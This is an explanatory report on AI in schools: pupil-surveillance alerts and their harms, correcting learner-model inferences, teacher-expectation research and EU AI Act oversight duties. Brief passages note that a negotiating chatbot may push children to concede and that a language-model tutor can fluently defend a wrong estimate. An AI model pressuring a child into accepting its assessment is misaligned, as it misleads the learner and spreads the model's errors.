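Gaggle, one of the largest American suppliers, monitors about 6 million pupils in roughly 1,500 school districts. *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025) reports that an algorithm scans what pupils write and search for on school devices and accounts, day and night. When it finds a possible sign of bullying, self-harm, suicide or violence, it sends a screenshot to a Gaggle employee. If the employee thinks the problem may be serious, the company alerts the school, and telephones if the danger seems imminent. In rare cases where nobody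 at the school answers, Gaggle may ask the police to check on the child.

GoGuardian says its product Beacon alerts designated school staff. The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* adds that the type of alert depends on the level of urgency, and that districts often rely on local police to check on pupils after hours. Lightspeed Alert can lead to a very fast response. At a Florida school that piloted it, a student journalist learned that two pupils had typed something threatening about a teacher and then deleted it. They "were taken away like five minutes later", she told Lurye.

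*School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that sell school monitoring products. Twelve said they monitored pupils around the clock, including outside school, and ten said they used AI to flag activity. Only six mentioned a team of people who review the flags. Two said their own staff respond to crises and may contact the police at their discretion. With many of these products, a school employee may therefore be the first person to read a flagged message, with no one having filtered out the obvious mistakes beforehand.

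Fast routing can also expose what pupils wrote. Gaggle's alerts contain links to screenshots, and until recently these links needed no password. When reporters asked the school district in Vancouver, Washington, for records about its monitoring, the district accidentally gave them access to almost 3,500 sensitive pupil documents that included names. Gaggle's links now require a login, but only after 72 hours. Gaggle says that staff who get an alert on their phones late at night must be able to open it immediately.

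### Lawrence, Kansas

The best public figures on false alarms come from Lawrence, Kansas, because the Associated Press obtained the school district's records. Over ten months, Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 that came from homework. Gaggle's own reviewers had already looked at the alerts, yet the district still received roughly 80 unnecessary ones a month.

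About one alert in three was worth pursuing, which isn't bad for software that looks for rare events. Officials also say it detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. But the officials themselves decided whether an alert was a "non-issue", and they could have been wrong about a pupil who insisted that everything was fine.

Some of the false alarms were hard for pupils to dispute. The school called in members of a photography class because Gaggle had flagged their pictures for nudity. The software had already deleted the pictures from their school accounts, so only pupils who had kept copies on their own devices could show that it was wrong. The district later adjusted the settings. Another pupil, Natasha Torkzaban, said the software flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

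In August 2025, Torkzaban and other current and former pupils sued the district, alleging unconstitutional searches of their files. The Lawrence Journal-World's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote* (2025) reported that the district had stopped using Gaggle by that October and moved to a similar product, ManagedMethods. In July 2026, a federal judge ordered the district to pay the pupils about $113,000 in legal fees and costs for breaking the state's open-records law when they asked about the software. The case itself was still going on, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees* (2026). The Knight Institute's *Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) comes from a separate lawsuit seeking records of another district's monitoring systems.

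### When an alert brought help, and when it brought the police

Staff in several districts say alerts have helped children. A counsellor in Vancouver, who gets three or four alerts a month, said families often don't know that anything is wrong, and that an alert can lead to help. In the Highline district near Seattle, a middle-school pupil who may have been a victim of trafficking used Gaggle to reach staff. The former superintendent said the pupil knew a member of staff was reading and was, in effect, asking for help. This example strongly supports monitoring, although a button marked "I need to talk to someone" might also have served the pupil.

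Other alerts brought in the police. In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee, whose friends had been teasing her about her tan and calling her Mexican, replied in a school chat with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle's software flagged it, and officers arrested her that morning. Her mother says they interrogated and strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. A court later put her under house arrest for eight weeks, required her to have a psychological evaluation and sent her to an alternative school for 20 days.

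Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school hadn't used the product as intended and should have treated the joke as "a teachable moment". But Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Under such a law, an adult who reads the message and sees that it is a stupid joke may have little power to stop what follows.

In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led the authorities to hospitalise pupils involuntarily 72 times under a state law, about once for every seven alerts. Some of those hospitalisations may have saved lives, but Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told the Associated Press that many children remember them as traumatic and damaging. The figures don't show how many of the 72 were necessary.

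Telling parents can do harm too. In the documents from Vancouver, at least six pupils had written about being gay or transgender, or about struggling with their gender, and may have been outed to school staff. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that a self-harm alert had led to a pupil being outed to an unsupportive family. A former pupil there said a teacher had promised to keep an assignment on mental health confidential, not knowing that the school was testing Gaggle. The software then alerted officials to something private that a classmate had disclosed. Most staff had found the software helpful, but the board voted in 2023 to stop using it.

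### Do the alerts prevent suicides?

Districts often buy monitoring software after a tragedy and when they have too few counsellors. EdTech Magazine's *How Digital Monitoring Became One School District’s Warning System* (2025) is a first-hand account from Littleton, Colorado, which had lost six pupils to suicide in four years. Littleton now employs someone full time to investigate alerts. RAND's *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (2024) links the spread of monitoring to a national shortage of mental health professionals.

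The most favourable outcome study is *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*. It compared 65 American counties where schools had used Beacon continuously with 1,236 control counties. The groups' youth suicide rates were similar before the pandemic. In 2021 and 2022, the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties, and the difference remained significant after the researchers allowed for demographic and regional differences.

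This evidence favours the software, but it is far from conclusive, and the study says that causal inferences are limited. Districts that bought Beacon and kept it may have hired counsellors or trained staff at the same time. A county's suicide rate includes young people whose schools didn't use the product. The study also has no data on whether an alert reached any of the children concerned, so it can't show how the software would have produced the difference. GoGuardian (2025) nevertheless cites it as part of a "proven track record of helping save lives".

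The company also points to Neosho, Missouri, where an average of two pupils a year died by suicide before the district adopted Beacon, and none in the four years afterwards that the company cites. If the long-term average was two a year, four years without a death would be very unlikely by chance. But a district is most likely to buy such software after an unusually bad period, so the earlier average may overstate its long-term rate. If that rate was one death every two years, the district would have a four-year stretch without any about 14% of the time. Among hundreds of districts, that would happen often, and a company will publicise the districts where it did.

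Suppliers' counts of lives saved are even weaker evidence. EFF, a digital-rights group, criticises Gaggle's claim to have saved 5,790 pupils between 2018 and 2023 because the company designed the measure. Such counts also cannot show what would have happened to those pupils without an alert.

In 2023, RAND researchers found "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. One of them, Benjamin Boudreaux, pointed out that more alerts won't prevent suicides if a school has too few counsellors to respond. Vancouver paid $328,036 for three years of Gaggle, which Bryan and Lurye compare to the cost of one extra counsellor. Nobody has tested whether Gaggle or an extra counsellor would help more pupils.

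### Pupils who stop writing

Monitoring can also make children harder to help. Zoe Reiland, a pupil in Owasso, Oklahoma, stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period, when she found out about Gaggle. "I was too scared to be curious," she said. The Vancouver counsellor said pupils find a workaround once they know the software is flagging them. If a pupil stops searching for help, she goes without the information she was looking for and the school gets no alert.

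Patterson replies that a school device isn't the place for unlimited self-exploration, and that the school will be held liable if a pupil makes a threat on one. This is fair for pupils who have their own phone, but pupils whose only device comes from the school have nowhere else to look things up, and O'Daffer and Bloss note that they are under heavier surveillance.

These individual accounts don't show how common such reactions are. According to research cited in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, most parents, teachers and administrators support monitoring for risks of harm, while pupils' attitudes are mixed. The Highline pupil relied on someone reading what they wrote. The Durham pupils were upset partly because nobody had told them about the monitoring, which a school can easily fix.

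### Who should hear first

When a child expresses ordinary frustration, it's enough to let her choose through the software whether her teacher is told. If her words suggest danger, the school shouldn't need her permission to share them, but it should have told her in advance who would read them.

Those words should go to the safeguarding lead, with the messages around them, so that the lead can recognise a joke or a homework essay before calling anyone. The lead should then usually talk to the girl before deciding whom else to tell. Her parents will often need to know quickly, because they are with her at night. But the lead should be able to delay telling them if the danger may come from home, or if telling them would reveal something such as her sexuality. The class teacher may need only an instruction, such as letting her leave the room when she asks. The school should call the police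 only as a last resort, when there is immediate danger that staff and parents can't deal with, although laws like Tennessee's may not allow the school to wait.

A school also has to decide who reads alerts at 11 p.m. or in August. If nobody does, the police may be the first adults to respond, or an alert may sit unread until morning. A school that can't staff those hours should at least have the product tell pupils that no one is reading and give them the number of a crisis line that is staffed then.

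## How is a wrong inference corrected, and how long should it last?

An inference can be wrong from the start, or it can become wrong a few days later. Suppose the software labels a girl "has not mastered adding fractions" on Friday, and she learns to do it over the weekend by practising on paper with her father. On Monday the label is still there, because the software has no record of that practice. The girl knows the label is out of date, but her teacher, who could override it, does not.

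An *open learner model* lets her see the label and sometimes challenge it. Bull and Pain (1995), in *Did I Say What I Think I Said*, described an early version in which the student and the system could each defend their own assessment of what the student knew and argue against the other's. One aim was to make the model more accurate.

### Four degrees of control

Later systems give the pupil anything from a read-only view to complete control. *AI in Education needs interpretable machine learning* (2018), which draws on work by Susan Bull and Judy Kay, describes several of these degrees. The girl's dispute would go differently under each:

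| Degree of control | What she can do on Monday | What happens to the label |
|---|---|---|
| View only | Look at the label and the four answers behind it | It stays until she answers more problems or her teacher changes it |
| Add evidence | Upload a photo of her weekend's work | The software weighs the photo against her four answers, and may or may not change the label |
| Edit | Change the label to "mastered" | It changes at once, whether or not she is right |
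| Negotiate | Object, ask for the reasons and propose a change | The software agrees, suggests a compromise or tests her |

Letting pupils edit an inference is the quickest way to correct it, but a pupil who wants to skip fractions could also change an inference that was right. Tanimoto (2005), in *Dimensions of Transparency in Open Learner Models*, describes this as a conflict between student control and the validity of the model. *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019) mentions anecdotal evidence that students trusted a tutoring system more when they couldn't change its assessment of them, perhaps because an assessment means less if anyone can rewrite it.

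An edit button alone is a weak safeguard, because people also miss errors they have the power to fix. Britland, in a University of Birmingham thesis, inserted false entries into an editable model without telling the participants. Most participants successfully corrected the misconceptions the model wrongly attributed to them, but none correctly edited the false statements about their knowledge.

### Settling the dispute with a few questions

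Negotiation often ends in a short quiz on the disputed skill. *Children's Interactions with Inspectable and Negotiated Learner Models* (Kerly and Bull, 2008) describes an example from CALMsystem, which showed children aged 10 and 11 its estimates of their science knowledge and let some of them discuss these with a chatbot. One child claimed a moderate level on evaporation, but the program's estimate was low. When the child asked why, the chatbot replied that the child had got three out of four questions wrong. The child asked for more questions and got two right. The program then raised its estimate to "good", which was higher than the child's own rating, so the child raised their rating to match.

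Two answers could change the estimate so much because CALMsystem gives recent answers more weight:

new score = (1−α) × old score + α × result

The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets how quickly old answers lose weight. If α is 0.3 and the old score is 0.20, two right answers raise it to 0.44 and then 0.61. CALMsystem labels scores below 0.25 "low" and scores from 0.50 to 0.75 "good".

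A knowledge-tracing estimate can also recover quickly. With the parameters used earlier, the girl's four wrong answers left her estimate at 0.11. Three right answers on Monday would raise it to 0.43, 0.80 and then 0.95, just enough to count as mastery.

A quiz this short will sometimes give the wrong result, and the pass mark determines which mistakes it makes. Suppose again that a pupil with the skill slips one time in ten and a pupil without it guesses correctly one time in five. If nobody learns during the quiz:

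| Pass mark | Pupils with the skill who pass | Pupils without the skill who pass |
|---|---|---|
| 2 out of 2 | 81% | 4% |
| 3 out of 3 | 73% | 1% |
| At least 2 out of 3 | 97% | 10% |

The most lenient rule seems best for choosing the girl's next problem. If she passes by luck, she will soon get harder problems wrong and the software can move her back, but if she fails unfairly, she would be stuck on work she has already mastered and might not bother to object again.

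The quiz also has to avoid whatever caused the original error. If the girl knows how to add fractions but keeps typing them upside down, three more typed answers will confirm the wrong label. A multiple-choice question, or one that she explains aloud to her teacher, would be a better test. American teachers told researchers in 2019 that they didn't want to judge disputes about skills, and a quiz can spare them from doing so. For a disputed claim such as "lost interest", the software could at least keep the pupil's account beside its inference. CALMsystem stores the two views separately for every topic.

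### What children do with an open model

Kerly and Bull tested CALMsystem with 25 pupils at a British primary school, divided into two groups of similar ability. One group could view the model and change their own ratings, and the other could also negotiate with the chatbot. Each child rated their own knowledge of six science topics on a four-level scale, and used the program for two hours in total over two sessions three weeks apart.

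At first, the average child disagreed with the program on 3.9 of the six topics. By the end, this had fallen to 1.5, and negotiation made a clear difference:

| | View only | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the number of disputed topics | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Average fall in the total gap between ratings, out of a possible 18 levels | 2.1 | 4.8 |
| Questions answered | 51 | 35 |

The children who negotiated came closer to the program's view despite answering fewer questions, so the discussion itself seems to have made them reconsider. At least one child in the view-only group disagreed on three more topics at the end than at the start.

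Kerly and Bull interpret the smaller gaps as more accurate self-assessment. But a child can also close the gap by giving in. The chatbot kept raising disagreements and suggesting that the child change their mind, and a 10-year-old might agree just to end the discussion. A better test would have compared the child's and the program's ratings with a separate exam, ideally after the researchers had deliberately made some of the program's estimates wrong. If children came to accept those false estimates too, negotiation would be spreading the program's errors.

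The experiment also doesn't show whether children overrate or underrate themselves. In its examples, one child claimed more than the program credited, while another had low confidence in a topic that the program rated "high". It didn't measure whether the children learned more science, either. Better evidence on schoolwork may come from algebra. *Toward Personalized XAI* reports that Long and Aleven found a positive effect there from an open learner model designed to support self-assessment.

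Children in the CALMsystem study had time set aside to look at their learner models, so their behaviour is weak evidence of whether pupils would open one by choice. Very young children can at least use simple versions. *Reactions to inspectable learner models* (Abu Issa, Bull and colleagues, 2005) included one designed for children as young as seven.

### Tutors that keep their memory in words

A tutor built on a language model can store its conclusions as sentences. After a girl's lesson on Friday, it might save "struggles with adding fractions and loses interest quickly", which the software would add to the model's instructions on Monday. She could understand that sentence more easily than a probability such as 0.11, and could correct it by typing. However, it could affect everything the tutor writes to her.

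*The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (2026) describes how even a numerical estimate can shape a conversation. In its example, knowledge tracing estimates whether a wrong answer was a slip or a sign that the pupil lacks the skill. If mastery seems unlikely and there are several possible misconceptions, the software instructs the language model to give a worked example and then guide the pupil closely through a similar problem. If mastery seems moderate, the pupil gets a hint. If Friday's estimate is still in place on Monday, one careless mistake could lead the tutor to give the girl a long explanation she doesn't need. The paper cautions that systems combining knowledge tracing with language models are at an early stage, and that researchers still need to check whether a language model's inferences about knowledge are reliable and stable.

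Developers have started to write explicit rules for updating these memories. *Agentic University* (2026), whose name suggests older learners, uses three:

- *Add* combines compatible evidence, so the girl's right answers on Monday would strengthen the estimate of her skill.
- *Replace* updates a goal, preference or constraint but keeps its history.
- *Keep conflicts* preserves observations that disagree, such as high confidence alongside repeated errors, so that the system can investigate later.

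The learner has to confirm any change to the study plan before it takes effect. This check is useful, but it doesn't cover the estimate behind the plan. The girl could refuse an easier set of problems while "has not mastered" stayed in her model, where it could prompt the same suggestion next week. The system also has three separately prompted language models assess the learner, but all three see the same evidence, so a misleading record could lead them all to a wrong assessment.

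*DeepTutor* (2026) describes an AI tutor that keeps past interactions searchable at several levels of detail. This could help a teacher trace a summary back to what the pupil did. But deleting the summary might achieve little if the tutor can write it again from the old conversation.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems with lasting memory, finds that tutors lack checks when they save something to memory and lack a way to recover the learner model after, for instance, a bad update. It ranks the learner's record as the most sensitive long-term record after the medical chart, but says "it is governed least". Some of the systems it covers also train what they learn from experience into the language model. If a tutor did this with claims about a child, deleting a sentence from its stored text would not be enough to remove a claim.

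Language models could also make open learner models easier to use. *Expert Cognition Dashboard* (2026) briefly describes OLiMent, which connects a conversational agent to an open learner model to help learners understand and assess their progress towards learning goals. But a language model can defend a wrong estimate as fluently as a right one. The workshop *Open Learner Models in the Age of Generative AI* (AIED 2026) focused on this tension between fluent explanation and a trustworthy model. A child who disputes an estimate with such a tutor needs to see her own answers, because the tutor can probably argue better than she can.

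### Five decisions that teachers may want to make separately

Correcting an inference is only one way to limit it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Configuring AI for Exploratory Learning*, asked 15 American educators to design AI support for career exploration, in which pupils find out about jobs and what might interest them. The group included classroom teachers, a principal, a school counsellor and two homeschooling parents. Each watched a five-minute video of what such a system might do. In most interviews, they then arranged cards on an online whiteboard to show how their own version would work, and twelve finished a board.

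From these interviews and designs, Chen and colleagues identified five decisions that people often treat as one:

| Decision | What educators proposed | The same decision about the girl |
|---|---|---|
| What the system uses | The district's own materials first; as little input from adults as possible | Does it use only her answers, or her chats too? |
| When activity becomes an inference | A timeline of each inference; a check with the pupil | Are four answers enough? |
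| Whether information persists | A memory, no memory, or a record the pupil carries | Does Friday's label still count on Monday? |
| Who receives it | Class summaries for administrators; individual patterns for a counsellor who formally advises the pupil | Does next year's teacher see it? |
| What follows | A conversation; an alert so that a teacher can redirect the pupil | Does she get easier work, or a visit? |

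Whether to draw an inference from an observation, how long to keep it, and whether to share it with anyone else are separate decisions. For example, a school could let software use the label "has not mastered" to pick the girl's next problem and still have it discard the label at the end of the lesson.

The educators cared about the second decision for practical reasons. One warned that if an activity felt like a standardised test, pupils would click through it and produce "junk data", which the AI might mistake for real interests. A ninth-grade industrial technology teacher wanted a timeline of each decision the AI made about a pupil's interests. This appears to have been the teacher's own idea, since the researchers' materials included an interest profile but no timeline. *AI in Education needs interpretable machine learning* describes a precedent in TARDIS, a program for practising job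 interviews that showed learners a timeline of the signals it had picked up and how it had interpreted them. A homeschooling father wanted to check the inference with the child. If the AI inferred an interest in science but the child preferred architecture or art, the mismatch would start a useful conversation.

Only four of the 12 boards dealt with memory, and they disagreed. A principal included a "memory keeper" that would store pupils' interests, choices and earlier experiences. A primary-school STEM teacher rejected any lasting memory because of school rules on collecting and sharing pupils' data. A high-school engineering teacher suggested that pupils download a record of their thoughts and upload it at the next session. Another board made the stored collection editable.

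With the portable record, a pupil could leave an embarrassing or outdated file behind. But the engineering teacher saw that the extra step might be a burden. Pupils who lose their files would also lose continuity, and they may be the ones who need it most.

Chen and colleagues distinguish keeping information from keeping an interpretation of it. The educators wanted to build on pupils' earlier work, but they didn't want AI to turn that work into a rigid profile. Someone therefore has to decide when to recheck an interpretation, when to stop using it and when to delete it.

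The study shows what 15 adults working in one Midwestern city wanted before they had used such a tool. No pupils took part, and nobody built the designs. The researchers supplied the "memory keeper" card, so the principal was accepting a suggestion. Teachers might be more comfortable with a lasting estimate of maths skill than of career interests, because a quiz can test fractions but career interests have no right answer.

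### What a label does to a teacher's expectations

A label that lasts can influence a teacher who has never met the child. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment Rosenthal and Jacobson published in 1968. They gave children at an American elementary school an ordinary IQ test but told the teachers that it could identify pupils who were about to show dramatic intellectual growth. They then gave the teachers the names of these "bloomers", who had been chosen at random and made up 20% of the school.

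Eight months later, the bloomers had gained nearly four IQ points more than the other children. Most of the advantage was in the first and second grades. Teachers also rated the bloomers as happier and more curious. Many people concluded that a teacher's belief about a child could be self-fulfilling.

Critics objected to the measurements. *Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ* (Raudenbush, 1984) recounts Robert Thorndike's arguments. He pointed out that young children's scores on a written test depend heavily on whether they are willing to try. The youngest pupils' first scores were unexpectedly low and erratic. Teachers also gave the final test themselves and may have coached the children they expected to do well.

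Raudenbush combined 18 experiments of this type and found an average effect of only 0.11 standard deviations, or less than two IQ points. But the effect depended strongly on how long the teachers had known the pupils before they received the false information:

| Weeks of contact beforehand | Experiments | Average effect, in standard deviations | Approximate IQ points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.32 | 5 |
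| 1 | 3 | 0.26 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.08 | 1 |
| More than 2 | 8 | −0.04 | −1 |

Teachers who already know a child seem to discount information that contradicts what they have seen. In one experiment where the teachers had known the children for a long time, 61% said afterwards that they hadn't expected the named children to improve.

The pattern also weakens Thorndike's objections. Among the experiments with little prior contact, the effect appeared even when the testers didn't know which children the researchers had named, and when they tested children individually. However, part of the difference may come from persuasion, because the researchers who reached teachers early often did more to convince them. In one experiment they also falsified the children's past grades, and in another the principal met each teacher to stress the results.

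The effect was strongest in first and second grade and returned in seventh grade, which makes it relevant to a 12-year-old. Raudenbush suggests that teachers in the middle grades had already heard about the children from colleagues, while seventh-grade teachers worked in junior high schools and had little contact with the pupils' old teachers. If a label followed the girl to a new school, her teachers would have the least reason to doubt it because they would know little else about her.

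*Teacher Expectations*, a later chapter by the psychologist Lee Jussim, concludes that these effects exist but are generally "weak, fragile, and fleeting", and that teachers' expectations predict achievement mainly because they are accurate. Learning and the Brain's *The Pygmalion Effect* quotes Jussim's finding that the effects don't build up greatly over time. It also reports that 40% of the studies in another review didn't account for how well pupils were doing at the start, which makes it hard to tell whether expectations influenced achievement or just predicted it correctly.

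The review by Wang (2018) notes that teachers base their expectations mostly on past achievement, though several studies found that pupils' social class, ethnicity, gender and appearance also influence them.

These experiments differ from the girl's case. Almost all of them raised teachers' expectations, because it would be unethical to lower them deliberately, so we learn less from them about the harm of a negative label. Most measured IQ, which may be harder to change than schoolwork. Raudenbush cites an earlier review in which the average effect on achievement was 0.38 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 for IQ. The experiments also gave teachers false information, while the girl's label might be true and lead to useful help.

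### Handing inferences to next year's teacher

The evidence on expectations suggests waiting two or three weeks before showing a new teacher old inferences about individual pupils. By then the teacher will have some knowledge of the pupils to weigh against the inferences. But an estimate of who can add fractions is most useful in the first week, when the teacher knows least.

A school could get much of the benefit without naming pupils. On the first day, the new teacher might learn that nine of the 28 pupils finished the previous year without mastering fractions, and set the whole class a short quiz. Later, the software could show a pupil's old estimate where it disagrees with their quiz result. If the girl's label still read "not mastered" but she got every question right, that would be evidence the label was out of date. If the old estimate was high and she did badly, the teacher might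 ask whether she had forgotten the method or had a bad morning.

Children with special needs are the strongest case for passing information on immediately. A teacher should know on the first day that a pupil is colour-blind, needs text read aloud or can't type quickly. Otherwise the child has to explain it again, and the software may misjudge the child in the meantime. But a family or specialist has confirmed these facts, and they don't justify keeping the "abusing hints" alert that the colour-blind pupil in the Lumilo classrooms set off.

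A lasting record of a child's needs can become out of date. *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) argues for models that educators and carers can change as a child's circumstances and needs change. Its example is a child who may be willing to communicate at home but not in the classroom. A school record that read "doesn't communicate" would wrongly apply what happens in the classroom to the child in general. A better entry would include where and when someone observed the behaviour, who recorded it, and when the family and the school will review it.

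Even an accurate entry can limit a child if people use it for the wrong purpose. A homeschooling parent in the study by Chen and colleagues considered letting adults filter out careers because of a pupil's disability, then decided that it "might be too limiting". A record that a boy needs large print should change the size of his text but not the choices he is offered.

### Expire, re-test or delete?

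A school has three main ways to stop an old inference from continuing to affect a child. No trial seems to have compared them, so schools have to use their judgement to choose.

| Approach | What happens to the girl's label | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The software drops it after, say, eight weeks | Takes nobody's time | Drops correct labels too |
| Re-test before reuse | She answers three questions before the software uses it again | Detects both learning and forgetting | Takes lesson time, and works only for skills |
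| Keep records, delete inferences | The four answers stay, and the software makes a new estimate when it needs one | The teacher can still see the reversed fraction | The same answers can produce the same label |

Re-testing is the best option for skills, provided the software does it sparingly. If the software has estimated 20 of a pupil's skills and each needs a three-minute quiz, testing them all would take an hour, while testing only the four that the next topic depends on would take 12 minutes.

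Some software already gives older answers less weight. In CALMsystem's formula with α at 0.3, an answer has only about 3% of its original weight after ten more answers. But the weight falls only when the pupil answers more questions, so it stays the same over a summer without fractions. This weighting therefore doesn't replace a re-test after a long break.

Expiry dates suit claims that no quiz can test. The label "frustrated" could reasonably expire at the end of the lesson, and "stuck" as soon as the pupil makes progress. A prediction that a child may drop out should expire when new attendance data and grades arrive, so that staff don't keep acting on last year's score. If a behaviour continues, the software will detect it again, and a teacher who thinks it matters can write and sign a note.

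Keeping the records while deleting the inferences works best for schoolwork. The girl's answer of 12/7 would remain, and a better model or a patient teacher might recognise the reversed fraction a year later. But anyone who has her four answers and the original parameters can calculate 0.11 again, so deleting the label achieves little unless newer answers count for more. For chats, the balance is different, because a pupil's own words may be far more private than the label drawn from them. A school would then have good reason to delete both. Deleting the records and keeping the inference is the worst combination, since nobody could check the claim or show that it was wrong. (The next section covers the legal rights to correct and delete data.)

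Deleting a label doesn't undo what people did because of it. If the school put the girl in a lower maths group in June, she will still be there in September, even if the software no longer stores any claim about her skill with fractions. Her new teacher may take the group as evidence of what she can do. When a label expires or turns out to be wrong, someone at the school also has to review the decisions that relied on it.

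## What does the law say about oversight and children's data?

A school might use the girl's mastery estimate to choose her next problem, write her report, or move her to a lower maths group. The law can treat these uses very differently, even though the estimate is the same. In the European Union, the AI Act regulates some uses of AI in schools, and data protection law gives children rights over information about them. The United Kingdom has a similar data protection law but no equivalent of the AI Act. The United States relies mostly on a 1974 student-privacy law, a law on children's online data, and rules that vary by state.

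### Which classroom systems the EU treats as high-risk

The AI Act's duties of human oversight apply only to systems that it classes as *high-risk*. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the current list, which has four entries for education. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples on both sides of each line:

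| Listed use | On the list | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding admission, or assigning pupils to schools and courses | Software that allocates children to schools | A chatbot that answers questions about admission |
| Evaluating learning outcomes, including to steer learning | AI that proposes marks for a test that counts | A pronunciation tool that plays no part in grades |
| Assessing the level of education a pupil will get | A tool that recommends beginner or advanced classes | A tool that helps pupils choose courses for themselves |
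| Detecting prohibited behaviour during tests | Keystroke and screen monitoring in an online exam | A plagiarism check on homework |

The last row doesn't cover AI-writing detectors that screen homework essays, because the Commission takes "tests" to mean supervised ones that count towards a grade. Even in Europe, the high-risk rules would not help a pupil falsely accused over essays, like the one in Maryland. Software that predicts who will drop out isn't clearly on the list either, unless a school uses its scores to place pupils.

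Some classroom tools may not count as AI under the Act. Its introductory text excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, so a tool that just applies a rule such as "idle after five minutes" is probably excluded.

The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. They aren't binding, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard calls them a strong indication of the Commission's likely approach. Secure Privacy, a compliance-software company, reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

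### Is a mastery estimate high-risk?

The Act's wording suggests that it is. The second entry covers evaluating learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process". A tutoring system that estimates whether the girl can add fractions and then picks her next problem seems to do that.

The Commission interprets the entry more narrowly, as covering only systems that contribute to *summative* assessment, which leads to a grade or qualification, and not those used only for *formative* assessment, which helps pupils improve as they learn. It says adaptive learning systems, intelligent tutoring systems and platforms that track engagement for teachers should not count as high-risk, because they generally don't make final decisions about a pupil's education.

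This makes sense in that one badly chosen problem does little harm. But it gives the Act's words about steering little effect, and the EU's Court of Justice could disagree. The draft also supports the opposite view in its discussion of the third entry, where software that works out the most suitable course or "training module" for a pupil to follow next counts as assessing the pupil's level. A module could be a year long or just three lessons on fractions.

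| What happens with the girl's estimate | Under the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| The software picks her next problem | Not high-risk |
| Her teacher sees it on a dashboard and offers help | Not high-risk |
| The software puts it in an end-of-unit report that her teacher uses for her grade | High-risk |
| The software recommends a lower maths group | Probably high-risk |
| The software moves her to an easier module | Unclear |

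Suppliers can't avoid having a system classed as high-risk under the EU AI Act by involving a teacher in its use. The European Commission reasons that human involvement doesn't change what a system is for, and points out that the Act already requires human oversight of every high-risk system.

Systems with a minor role, such as sorting applications by year group, are exempt unless they do *profiling*, which means automated processing of personal data to evaluate things such as a person's behaviour or ability. A learner model does this almost by definition. However, profiling only removes the exemption for a system whose use is already on the list, so a tutor that only chooses practice problems stays off the list even if it profiles learners.

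A school can also change a system's risk class by using it for a new purpose. Under Article 25, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the legal duties of its provider. For example, if a supplier sells a tutoring system for practice only and a school starts using its estimates to assign maths groups, the school could become responsible for the technical documentation and the formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements, which few schools could manage.

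### What the overseer and the school must do

Article 14 is addressed mainly to suppliers. They must build a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can do the five things listed on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The examples here are for a tool that recommends maths groups:

| What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for the teacher |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice when something is wrong | Knowing that it marks reversed fractions as simply incorrect |
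| Stay aware of automation bias | Judging the girl's work before seeing the recommendation |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing what an estimate of 0.94 means and how many answers it is based on |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Keeping her in her present group |
| Intervene in the system or stop it | Halting all recommendations after a faulty update |

These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". They concern what the overseer is able to do, and Article 14 doesn't set a share of errors that the overseer must catch. A supplier could provide everything in the table without anyone having tested whether teachers notice wrong recommendations.

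The European Commission's *Article 26* page describes the school's duties. The school must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and support them. It must also follow the supplier's instructions and monitor how the system works. If the school has reason to think the system presents a risk to pupils' health, safety or rights, it must stop using the system and tell the supplier and the authorities. It must also tell pupils when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them.

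Schools must keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. Six months may be too short. If a tool lowers the girl's estimate in September and the school deletes the log in March, her parents can't use it to trace the problem when the school assigns maths groups in June.

Before first using a high-risk system, a state school must also assess how it could affect pupils' fundamental rights. The assessment must describe the arrangements for oversight and complaints. Under Article 86, a person who suffers significant harm from a decision based on such a system can ask the school to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, this right applies only where no other EU law provides it.

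### The delay to December 2027

These duties don't apply yet. Schools and suppliers were due to comply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in July 2026. The high-risk rules for education will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the technical standards were late and that national authorities weren't ready. The standards matter because a supplier that follows them can presume it complies. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, which covers suppliers' quality management.

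Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that systems already on the market before December 2027 come under the rules only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if no one modifies them. A state school that buys a placement tool in November 2027 might therefore use it for nearly three years before the oversight duties apply, while a private school might never have to comply if the tool's design stays the same.

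The amendment also softened one of the few duties that cover ordinary tutoring systems. Schools and suppliers used to have to *ensure* that their staff understood AI well enough to use it, but now they have to take measures to *support* this understanding. The ban on inferring emotions from pupils' faces and voices has applied throughout.

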